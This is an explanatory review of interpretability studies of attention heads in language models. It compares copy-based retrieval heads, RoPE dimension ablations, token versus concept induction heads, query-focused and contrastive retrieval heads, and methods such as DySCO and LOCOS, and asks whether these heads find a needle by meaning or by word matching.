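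Other models gained less. At 128K, Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62, but training with randomly masked heads worked about as well. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gained about half a point at 64K, their maximum context length. Ma and Okazaki suggest that these models spread copying over more heads, so masking the top ones produces a weaker contrast to learn from. They evaluated only one training run for each experiment, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

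In Llama 3.1, the copy scores of the 40 masked heads rose by an average of 0.051, while those of the other heads hardly changed. That fits the idea that the training strengthened the masked heads. But the training could alter the whole model, so the better results may not come from these heads. Citation and re-ranking require the model both to judge which passages are relevant and to write the right labels for them, and the scores don't show which ability improved.

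When Ma and Okazaki masked more than 60 of Llama 3.1's top copying heads, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 53% to below 10%. A model with that many heads masked may therefore fail a needle test for reasons other than a loss of retrieval.

### Disrupting where the heads read

Bayram, in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, goes some way towards separating a head's search from its copying. The study concerns rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which most current open models use. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. With heads of 128 dimensions, pair $i$ (from 0 to 63) turns by

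$$\theta^{-2i/128} \text{ radians per token}$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed number called the base. Developers often raise the base to prepare a model for longer texts, which makes most of the pairs turn more slowly.

Bayram first asked whether a high base prevents retrieval heads from forming, and found no sign that it does. Llama 2 7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads; Llama 3.1 8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47; and Qwen2.5-7B, with a base of 1 million, had 59. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the base.

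These counts use a looser rule than Wu and colleagues'. A head qualifies if, at the position where the answer begins, its strongest attention often falls on the needle, whichever needle token that is. Bayram compared this rule with a stricter score based on attention from the answer's tokens to the needle. Lists of equal length chosen by the two rules shared about 64% of their heads in OLMo-2 7B and about 36% in Qwen2.5-7B. The heads that attend to the needle when the answer begins may therefore partly differ from those that attend to it while the model copies the rest of the answer.

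Masking the 87 heads found by the looser rule in OLMo-2 cut accuracy on the secret-passphrase test from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 58 heads left accuracy at 58%. The number of heads found is less reliable. In 45 versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, it stayed near 100 for a long time and then jumped to between 300 and 449, which is hard to reconcile with the 87 in the finished model.

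In the most informative experiment, Bayram left the heads in place but set some of the rotary dimensions to zero in the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2, using texts of 4,096 tokens. Since RoPE doesn't act on values, this should change which tokens a head attends to without changing what it would output from a given token.

| Dimensions set to zero (of 128) | Slowest-turning | Random |
|---|---|---|
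| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 fastest-turning dimensions did no harm, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. The slow dimensions also mattered in four other models (Gemma 2, Mistral and two sizes of Qwen2.5). In Qwen2.5-7B, however, removing them also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the damage was not limited to retrieval.

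Damaging the queries and keys of these heads stops them from retrieving the needle, even though the OV circuits that would write the answer are intact. Even an ordinary needle test therefore requires more than the ability to copy.

The slow dimensions hardly turn in a text of this length. With OLMo-2's base of 500,000, even the fastest of the eight slowest pairs needs about 600,000 tokens for a full turn, so over 4,096 tokens it turns by less than three degrees. That gives almost no information about position, although Bayram suggests that these dimensions matter because they encode position over long distances. They are better suited to comparing the content of two tokens regardless of the distance between them. This test doesn't show whether that comparison is between identical words or related meanings, because "secret passphrase" appears in both the question and the needle.

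## Token copying and concept copying: two kinds of induction head

An induction head copies one token at a time, and the copy score for retrieval heads rewards the same behaviour. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) call these familiar heads token induction heads and report that models also have **concept induction heads**, which copy a whole word as a unit of meaning. A model that can copy by meaning might also search by meaning, so concept induction heads are an obvious candidate for finding the needle when the question is reworded.

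The distinction between token copying and concept copying comes from the psychology of reading. People can sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it whole. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he still had access to the words' meanings but could no longer sound them out. Feucht and colleagues looked for a similar split in language models.

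### Telling the two kinds of head apart

Tokenizers often cut a word into pieces that mean nothing on their own. For example, "waxwing", the name of a bird, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies single tokens will make "w" more likely at the point where the word should start. A head that copies the whole word should also help the model produce "ax" one step later.

To test for this, the researchers wrote a prompt with a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again followed by "w". They made a corrupted version by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that the model had no "waxwing" to copy. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. The head's score is the resulting rise in the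 probability of "ax", averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and terms that each span several tokens:

$$\text{concept copying score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\right]$$

Here $c_2$ is the word's second token. The token copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures how much the probability of the first random token rises.

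Feucht and colleagues scored every head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B on token copying and concept copying. Few heads ranked near the top on both, and the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When the researchers measured the second token of a random sequence, the largest effects were at most a third as big as with real names, which suggests that heads do not score well on concepts only because they copy several tokens at once, whatever the tokens are.

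Individual heads had tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, and the next head raised it by roughly a tenth of that. The evidence for concept heads therefore comes mainly from experiments that disable or transplant many of them together.

Concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The scoring method probably accounts for some of this. It inserts a head's output at one position and measures the effect at the next position, so a later layer has to move the information between them, and a head in the last layer cannot score above zero.

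The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". The model has not processed the whole word until it reaches the last piece, so it can store the word's meaning there. Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with "cardinals", which splits into "card" and "inals". At "inals", the concept heads would extract information related to sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the sentence.

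A head's copying score correlates moderately with where it attends. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation was 0.63 between the token copying score and attention to the next token, and 0.44 between the concept copying score and attention to the end of the word. A few heads do both kinds of copying.

### Disabling each kind of head

For the main experiment, the researchers gave the models numbered lists of ten words, each followed by a second list that stopped just before the tenth item. Depending on the task, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals or exact copies. In the "nonsense" version, the items were random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts. An answer counted as correct if its first token was right, and the researchers left out pairs of words that began with the same token.

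They then disabled heads from the top of each ranking by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 ordinary documents. The table summarises the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Example | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | random tokens, repeated exactly | fails | little effect |
| Translation | "chiens" to "dogs" | little effect | large drop |
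| Synonyms and antonyms | "messy" to "neat" | little effect | large drop |
| Copying English words | "coin" to "coin" | little effect | little effect |

The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads disabled (8% of the model's heads). The model could still copy English words with either kind of head disabled, presumably because the other kind can also copy them.

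This pattern is stronger evidence than a single drop in accuracy would be, because each group of heads serves as a control for the other. If disabling the concept heads had damaged the model in general, the model should also have become worse at copying nonsense. Likewise, general damage from disabling the token heads should have made it worse at translation.

The two kinds of head were less distinct in other models. Disabling concept heads in OLMo 2 also harmed nonsense copying, and disabling token heads in Pythia also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they note that Pythia was trained on much less data (0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others), so its two routes may not have fully separated. Even in Llama 2, the separation was weaker for single-token words, where the end of the word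 is also the next token.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase text that it would otherwise have copied. The researchers showed it a sentence twice and let it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly, while the altered model changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", left out "not without pleasure", and turned "in many cases" into "many times". Llama 3 8B did something similar with code, replacing a four-line loop with one line that did the same job.

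These are a few examples, and not all the paraphrases are good. Llama 2's version of the code did something different from the original. With 32 heads disabled, Pythia wrote that it had found the comments to be generally true, which the original sentence doesn't mention. With 16 disabled, its paraphrase was much closer to the text.

Llama 2's paraphrase also kept unusual phrases word for word, including "opalescent light" and "fiery orb". A model without its main token heads can therefore still reproduce exact words, at least when they are meaningful. The same may be true of a name in a needle, so a copied "Yuki" would not show whether the model had used token copying or concept copying.

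### What concept heads carry

A further experiment suggests that concept heads carry meanings that don't belong to any one language. Feucht and colleagues had Llama 2 translate the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian and recorded the output of its concept heads. They then inserted this output while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often produced the Chinese word for "child", and the effect was strongest with about 80 heads.

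The choice of language seems to depend on function vector heads, which help the model represent what task it is doing. In a similar transplant from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, these heads switched the output to English without changing the word's meaning. Disabling them also damaged translation. The two groups of heads overlap, since the top-scoring concept head in both Llama models is also the top function vector head.

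The associations that NoLiMa relies on, such as the one between an opera house and its city, go beyond a word's own meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) provide some evidence on these in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They combined the OV matrices of 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B and used the result to transform the model's internal representations of words. They then tested sums such as Athens minus Greece plus China, which should come out closest to Beijing. These sums worked 80% of the time after the transformation and 47% without it, so the output of concept heads does reflect the relation between a country and its capital.

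However, the method failed on some other relations, including the one between national parks and the US states they are in, which is much like NoLiMa's pairing of a building with a city. The researchers suggest that such relations may be too complex for the model to encode so directly. The experiment also concerns only the OV circuit, so it doesn't test whether "Dresden" in a question would lead a concept head to attend to "Semper Opera House".

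### How separate the two routes are

Earlier work had found a head that seems to belong to both routes. Olsson and colleagues described a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that copied repeated random tokens exactly, as an induction head should, but also helped to translate between English, French and German. As the model wrote the translation, the head attended to the words in the original sentence whose meaning should come next. It jumped around the sentence because the languages order their words differently.

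Concept heads may also start out as token heads. Feucht and colleagues scored heads in versions of OLMo 2 saved during training, and some of the eventual concept heads scored high on token copying first. But strong token copying doesn't seem to be a necessary stage. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a training objective that left out tokens an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model, but it still developed concept heads. On tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, the two models differed by a statistically significant amount in 22 cases, and the model trained without those tokens did better in 13 of them.

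Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applied the distinction to a task closer to retrieval. The model reads that a technician "thought that he had been having a bad day" and that a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". It then has to choose the pronoun in a new sentence about the technician. The researchers looked for heads that favour the technician's pronoun, which they call concept-level copying, and heads that favour the most recent pronoun, which they call token-level copying.

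Disabling 11 concept-level heads cut the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B from 80% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 29 concept-level heads cut accuracy from 88% to 30%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 100% to 96%, no more than with random heads. Each model was tested on only 50 examples. The researchersYet found the heads with their own procedure, so these may not be the heads that Feucht and colleagues would have picked. "Concept" here also means the link between a person and a pronoun, which is a single token, rather than the meaning of a word split into several tokens.

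### The matching words in these experiments

The ablations are good causal evidence that copying by identity and copying by meaning can depend on different parts of a model. They provide much less evidence about searching by meaning, because nearly all of these tasks contain a literal match that the model can use to locate what to copy.

In the translation task, the tenth word in the French list and the gap in the English list both follow the number 10. The model can find the right word by matching the number or tracking its position in the list, and needs the word's meaning only to produce the answer. The procedure for finding concept heads also allows literal matching, because the random tokens before "waxwing" appear twice. So does the pronoun task, because its final sentence repeats the word "technician".

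In translation, a head can thus still find the right place by matching words, but it can't copy the answer word for word. NoLiMa removes the word match and leaves an answer that can be copied, so a head's ability to turn "chiens" into "dogs" doesn't show that it could help to find a NoLiMa needle. The prompts in these experiments are also short, so the results don't show what happens when thousands of other tokens compete with the right one.

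The paraphrases are a partial exception. After the model changes a phrase, its text no longer matches the original exactly, but it still draws on the right part of the sentence. It may then be matching by meaning, though many identical words remain to guide it.

A direct test would be to disable concept heads and token heads in turn on NoLiMa, using both the question that names the opera house and the one that names Dresden. If concept heads help the model search by association, disabling them should lower accuracy more on the Dresden question than on the opera house question.

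### Overlap with retrieval heads

No published study seems to have measured how many concept induction heads are also retrieval heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* does not discuss retrieval heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* notes that retrieval heads and ordinary induction heads need not be the same heads, but does not compare them. Gema and colleagues compare their heads on NoLiMa with copy-paste heads but not with concept heads.

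From the definitions alone, the copy score could include some concept heads and miss others, depending on how the tokenizer splits the needle. While the model writes "window", a concept head attends to "ane", so the copy score gives it no credit. If the word is a single token, as "sandwich" may be, the same head would attend to the token the model is writing and get credit. Both teams studied Llama 2 7B, so comparing their lists of heads should be fairly easy.

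Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) made the closest existing measurement in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They ran a needle test with the needle in one language and the question and answer in another. A head scored a point when its strongest attention was on the needle token that corresponded in meaning to the token the model was writing. They called the heads found this way retrieval-transition heads and compared them with copy-paste retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads.

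The two top-15 lists shared zero to six heads and the two top-50 lists shared 25 to 30, depending on the language. Two random lists of 50 would share only about three, so the groups are clearly related, although Patel and colleagues emphasise how small the overlap is among the highest-ranked heads. The top transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, and many of the top copy-paste heads were in the last three.

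Masking 25 transition heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut its average score on math problems in four languages from 60.7 to 6.7. Masking 25 copy-paste heads cut it to 38.9, and masking 25 random heads cut it to 52.0. Each problem and its answer were in the same language, so the transition heads matter even when the model has nothing to translate. But some of the damage was not specific to retrieval. On German exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong under both kinds of masking, its output was incoherent 64% of the time with transition heads masked and 13% of the time with copy-paste heads masked.

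## Query-focused retrieval heads

The copy score measures a head's behavior only while the model writes its answer. By then the model has read the whole question and may already have found the needle. Zhang and colleagues instead score heads by their attention while the model reads the question, and call the highest-scoring ones query-focused retrieval heads, or QRHeads. They argue that the copy score misses heads that retrieve by meaning. If so, QRHeads may be the heads that find a needle whose words the question doesn't repeat.

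### Attention from the question to the passage

The method needs a set of examples, each with a long text, a question placed after it, and a label for the passage that answers the question. It doesn't need the answer itself. For each question token, Zhang and colleagues add up the attention weights that a head gives to all the tokens of the relevant passage. They average these sums over the question's tokens, then over the examples:

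$$\text{query-focused score of head } h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,d)\in T}\ \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in d}\alpha^{h}_{i,j}$$

Here $T$ is the set of examples, $q$ is a question, $d$ is the passage that answers it, and $\alpha^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. The score is 0 if the head puts no attention on the relevant passages and 1 if it puts all of its attention on them.

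A few examples are enough to identify these heads. Zhang and colleagues used either 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember long conversations, or 128 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them. To rank passages, they kept 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in Llama 3.1 70B, or about 1% to 2% of all heads.

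In the following constructed example, the question is "Who visited Dresden", each word is one token, and the first three columns of numbers give the attention from each word to the needle.

| Head | "Who" | "visited" | "Dresden" | Score | Score with an empty question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

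Head F has the higher score, but it attends to the needle whatever the question is, perhaps because of the needle's position. The last two columns show a correction for this. The researcher runs the model again with an empty question, such as "N/A", and subtracts the attention the head still gives the needle.

Zhang and colleagues apply the correction when they use the chosen heads to rank passages, but not when they choose the heads, so their list could include a head like F. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, apply it when choosing the heads.

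### Masking query-focused and copy-paste heads

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads are also among the top 32 copy-paste heads. The top-64 lists share 32 heads. Two random lists would share about one head if each had 32 and about four if each had 64, so the two groups are clearly related, although Zhang and colleagues stress how different the lists are.

Chance variation in the examples explains little of the difference. Zhang and colleagues chose query-focused heads for Llama from three separate samples of Natural Questions, and any two of the top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads. The kind of example may explain more, because the query-focused heads were chosen using questions about conversations and the copy-paste heads using needle tests.

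Masking the top 32 query-focused heads made Llama fail the ordinary needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copy-paste heads did much less harm, even though researchers had found them with a needle test. The difference was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where masking 16 query-focused heads again did more harm than masking 16 copy-paste heads, but the gap narrowed when 32 were masked.

A model may need these heads to copy a sentence because they gather information about the needle while the model reads the question, and other heads then use that information to find the words to copy. Alternatively, the same heads may also read from the needle while the model writes. Masking a head only while the model reads the question, or only while it writes, would separate the two explanations, whereas masking it throughout the run disables it at both times.

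### "Semantic" heads in CompressKV

A looser score for the answering stage also finds heads that matter more than copy-paste heads. *CompressKV* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to save memory. A model stores a key and a value for every token it reads, and this store, the KV cache, becomes very large for a long text. CompressKV discards most of the cache, using the attention of selected heads to decide which tokens to keep.

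To select the heads, the researchers look at the steps where the model writes a correct answer token. At each of these steps they add up the head's attention to the whole answer in the text:

$$\text{semantic retrieval score of head } h = \sum_{t:\,y_t\in A}\ \sum_{j\in A}\alpha^{h}_{t,j}$$

$A$ is the answer's span in the text and $y_t$ is the token the model writes at step $t$. A head can score well without attending most to the token being written. Heads C and D in the earlier example had a copy score of zero, but they would score well here because a good share of their attention went to the needle.

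Masking the top 30 query-focused retrieval heads lowered Mistral 7B's score on the needle test by about 74%, while masking the top 30 copy-paste heads lowered it by about 12%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The strict copy-paste definition thus seems to leave out many of the heads that an ordinary needle test depends on.

Lin and colleagues call these semantic retrieval heads because they can attend to related words. While the model writes "sandwich", a head may attend to "eat" or "a thing". But those words are near "sandwich" in the needle, so the head could be attending to them because of their position. The score also measures attention from the answer, not from the question, so it is weak evidence of how the model found the needle. The name doesn't mean that anyone has shown these heads to work on paraphrased questions.

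CompressKV takes the four highest-scoring heads in each layer and keeps in the cache the tokens these heads attend to most from the last eight tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Lin and colleagues compared this with SnapKV, which doesn't select particular heads. With room for 256 tokens per layer, using the selected heads raised Mistral's average on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, from 43.8 to 45.0. The score with the full cache was 47.8. So heads chosen for what they do during the answer are also somewhat useful for finding relevant text before it.

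### A better score or better examples?

Zhang and colleagues changed both how they score heads and which examples they score them on. To separate the effects, they also computed the query-focused score on needle tests, the same kind of data that the copy score uses.

They then ranked passages by how strongly the chosen heads attended from the question to each passage. The re-ranking scores in the table come from BEIR, a collection of search tests from different fields, with the passages in random order. These scores go up to 100 and are higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. Recall is the percentage of relevant LongMemEval passages that the heads placed near the top. Every row except the one for all heads uses 16 heads.

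| Heads | Examples used to choose them | Llama 3.1 8B, re-ranking | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen2.5-7B, re-ranking | Qwen2.5-7B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All | none | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Copy-paste | needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused | needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
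| Query-focused | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Most of the improvement in re-ranking comes from the new score. For Llama, the score adds 3.4 points when the needle data stay the same, and switching to realistic questions adds at most another 0.7. Recall depends more on the examples used to choose the heads. The new score raises Llama's recall by 1.9 points, and choosing the heads on LongMemEval adds 2.2 more. The 70 questions used to choose them come from the same benchmark as the recall test, but Zhang and colleagues excluded them from the evaluation.

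This comparison favours the query-focused heads because it ranks passages by the same quantity used to select them. A copy-paste head that becomes active only when the answer begins would look useless here even if it were essential to the model. The masking experiments are therefore better evidence of which heads the model needs.

Even so, the copy-paste heads outperformed all heads together, by a wide margin on Llama's recall. Many of them must already attend to the relevant passage while the model processes the question, as expected from the overlap between the lists.

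The advantage over using all heads also depends on the order of the passages. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 200 passages sorted by BM25, the keyword formula. The query-focused heads scored 49.7 and all heads 48.5, a much smaller gap than with shuffled passages. The model scored 46.3 when asked to write out a ranking, a few passages at a time. With Llama 3.1 70B, the written ranking did better than the query-focused heads (51.9 against 50.1), but it required more than 200 calls to the model.

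### Attention to the wrong passages

The query-focused score counts a head's attention to the right passage but not its attention to wrong ones. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* that this can select poor heads. Suppose one head gives the right passage 0.30 of its attention and a distractor 0.40, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.01. The first head has the higher score, but only the second would rank the right passage above the distractor.

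Their alternative divides the right passage's share by the total for all the candidates:

$$\text{contrastive score of head } h = \frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{k} e^{s_h(d_k^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s_h$ is the average attention from the question to a passage, $d^+$ is the right passage, and the $d_k^-$ are wrong ones. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the score responds to small differences. For each question, the researchers used 49 wrong passages that a search model had ranked as similar to it.

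The difference matters most on Quora, a test of finding other questions with the same meaning as the query. Many of the wrong candidates are near-duplicates of the query. The table gives re-ranking scores using eight heads chosen by each method.

| Model | All heads | Query-focused heads | Contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81.1 | 71.5 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
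| Qwen3-4B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 83.1 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

On Quora, query-focused heads did worse than all heads together in every model. The search that supplied the candidates scored 86.7, and none of the methods improved on it. Averaged over all 15 search tests, the query-focused heads beat all heads together in three of the four models, and the contrastive heads scored highest in all four.

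NoLiMa's newspaper sentence about Dresden is a distractor of this kind. A head that gave the needle a good share of its attention could rank high as a query-focused head even if it gave the newspaper sentence more.

The contrastive heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Tran and colleagues could leave out the last half of each model's layers with almost no effect on the rankings. The information needed to rank passages by relevance is thus available long before the layers that produce the answer.

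### Strengthening attention during generation

Query-focused heads can find the right passage but give it too little attention for the model to use it. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a task where the model reads a list of links between points and writes out the path from one point to another. Every point on the path has only one outgoing link, so at each step the model only has to look up the next point.

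As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% by attention. But the share of their attention that went to it fell sharply, about in line with accuracy. This is consistent with attention dilution, although the top 5% is a loose standard, since it would include 50 links in a list of 1,000.

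DySCO, the method that Ye and colleagues built on this finding, adjusts attention at every step of the reply:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention of the query-focused heads. It blends this average with the one from the previous step to smooth out sudden changes.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together receive 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
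3. It adds a constant, $\log\beta$, to the raw attention scores of the selected tokens in all of the model's heads, then runs the whole model to choose the next token.

Adding $\log\beta$ to a raw score multiplies its exponential by $\beta$. If the needle were the only token selected, its weight in the earlier formula for dilution would become

$$\frac{\beta e^{s}}{\beta e^{s}+N}$$

With $s = 8$ and $N = 32{,}000$, setting $\beta$ to 2 would raise the weight from 0.09 to 0.16. In practice the method selects many tokens, so any competing tokens among them get the same boost.

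The method needs no training. On the path task at 16K, it raised accuracy from 19% to 33% for Qwen3-8B and from 32% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. At 32K, Qwen3-32B improved from 21% to 33%, but Qwen3-8B only from 1% to 2%. Sharpening all attention scores equally, with a setting tuned for each length, helped much less, bringing Qwen3-8B to 25% at 16K.

In texts of 128K tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER, which tests claims about whole books. The model also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, where it must find one conversation among many similar ones. But Ye and colleagues had chosen the method's settings on MRCR, so MRCR is not an independent test of it.

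Two controls measure the effects of the choice of heads and of repeating the selection at each step. The first uses randomly chosen heads to select the tokens. The second uses the query-focused heads but selects the tokens only once, at the start of the reply. The results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | LongBench v2, 64K | Path task, 16K | ∞Bench multiple choice, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
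| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| DySCO with tokens selected once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

Randomly chosen heads produced almost none of the gain on the path task but nearly half of the gain on LongBench v2. Some of the improvement on realistic documents therefore comes from concentrating attention on tokens that many kinds of head already attend to strongly.

DySCO adds little to the total computation, because most of the computation goes into reading the text. But it slows text generation by a factor of about 1.7, from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second in the researchers' test.

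The path task also helps explain the masking results. Zhang and colleagues chose these heads for their attention from the question, but in this task the same heads also attend to the relevant text while the model writes. Masking them in a needle test therefore probably disrupts the answering stage too. However, the path task doesn't test whether the heads can match a paraphrase, because once the model has written the name of a point, the link it needs begins with that same name, and an induction head could find it.

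### Do these heads search by meaning?

Zhang and colleagues write that their score captures "semantic relevance" and doesn't rely only on verbatim copying. The score doesn't require copying, but it counts attention to the relevant passage whatever the cause. A head that only matched identical words would score well on "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?", because the needle repeats most of the question.

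Realistic examples have this problem too. The question-answering tests in NoLiMa's comparison had overlap scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, so people's questions usually share many words with the passages that answer them. Nobody has reported the overlap for the examples Zhang and colleagues used to choose their heads.

Some evidence suggests that the heads use more than shared words. On LongMemEval, BM25 placed 57.5% of the relevant passages in the top five, compared with 85.6% for Llama's query-focused heads. In the BEIR test with 200 passages, BM25 had chosen all the candidates, so most of them must have shared words with the query. The heads still improved the ranking, raising the average score from 38.4 to 49.7. They could have done this partly by matching phrases or weighting the shared words better, so these results don't separate retrieval by meaning from word matching.

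Wang and colleagues tested eight models that accept sound and video as well as text. The needle is a six-digit number in a long video, either read out by a synthetic voice or shown on a banner for one second, and the written question is "What is the secret number?" The question consists of text tokens and the needle consists of audio or video tokens, so a head can't find the needle by matching identical tokens.

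A small group of heads nevertheless attended strongly from the question to the number. Of the top 5% of heads, 69% to 83% were the same for the spoken and the displayed number. When Wang and colleagues disabled the top 5% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy on spoken numbers fell from 98.3% to zero. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 96.9%.

So heads chosen by this kind of score don't need literal matches. But "number" is much closer in meaning to a string of digits than "Dresden" is to an opera house, and a voice reading out digits may stand out in a video anyway. The heads also varied with the target. Those that found spoken digits and those that found displayed digits were more similar to each other than to those that found natural images.

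Query-focused heads seem to belong to a general locating stage that uses shared words when there are any and associations when there are not, rather than to a separate route for meaning. The case for two kinds of induction head rested on evidence that disabling token heads spared translation, while disabling concept heads spared the copying of nonsense. Query-focused heads show no such contrast, because masking them breaks the ordinary needle test, where the question repeats the needle's words and the answer can be copied.

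Other ablations suggest a general role. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues chose query-focused heads on eight tasks that involved extracting facts from American companies' annual filings. In each of three models, disabling the heads chosen on one task also reduced performance on many of the others. Putting back the heads' original outputs recovered much of the probability that the right answer had lost, but the outputs of other heads did not. These heads therefore seem to pass on information about the answer as well as its location, although some recovery is expected from putting back what the ablation removed.

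These heads may also matter for tasks other than retrieval. Wang and colleagues disabled 14 heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that ranked high for both spoken and displayed numbers. The model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, fell by 22 points more than when they disabled random heads.

No published study seems to have ablated query-focused heads on NoLiMa, the obvious benchmark for testing whether these heads can locate a needle by association. Gema and colleagues disabled several groups of heads on NoLiMa, including copy-paste heads and heads that attend to the needle while the model writes the answer, but they did not include heads chosen by attention from the question. The closest evidence comes from *UNREAL*, where one model's attention queries and keys ranked NoLiMa passages better than chance, but that experiment disabled no heads.

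A simpler test, without ablation, would compute the query-focused score twice for the same needle and haystack, once with the question about the opera house and once with the question about Dresden. This is possible because the score doesn't depend on the answer. Heads that only match words should lose nearly all their score on the second question, even in a short text, while heads that can follow the association should keep much of it. Repeating the test with longer haystacks would show how quickly their score falls.

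## Heads scored by what they write, tested on NoLiMa

The copy score and the query-focused score both depend on where a head attends. Neither measures what the head writes, so two heads that attend equally to the needle can get the same score even if only one helps the model produce "Yuki". Gema and colleagues therefore score heads by their effect on the answer, a method they call Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS. They tested it by disabling heads on NoLiMa.

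### Measuring the push towards the answer

After its last layer, a model compares the list of numbers at the current position with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's score. Anything a head writes in the direction of the vector for "Yuki" therefore makes "Yuki" more likely to come next. The head's contribution from a single position in the text is

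$$\phi_{t,j} = u_y^{\top} o_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\,\left(u_y^{\top} W_O v_j\right)$$

Here $o_{t,j}$ is what the head writes at step $t$ after reading position $j$, and $u_y$ is the vector for the correct token. The attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ comes from the QK circuit. The part in brackets comes from the OV circuit and measures how strongly the head would push towards the answer if all its attention were on position $j$.

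Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first gives that position 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its contribution is about 0. The second gives it only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. A score based on attention would pick the first head. The example explains the method but isn't evidence that such heads exist, because they call the 0.08 and 1.3 illustrative in an appendix.

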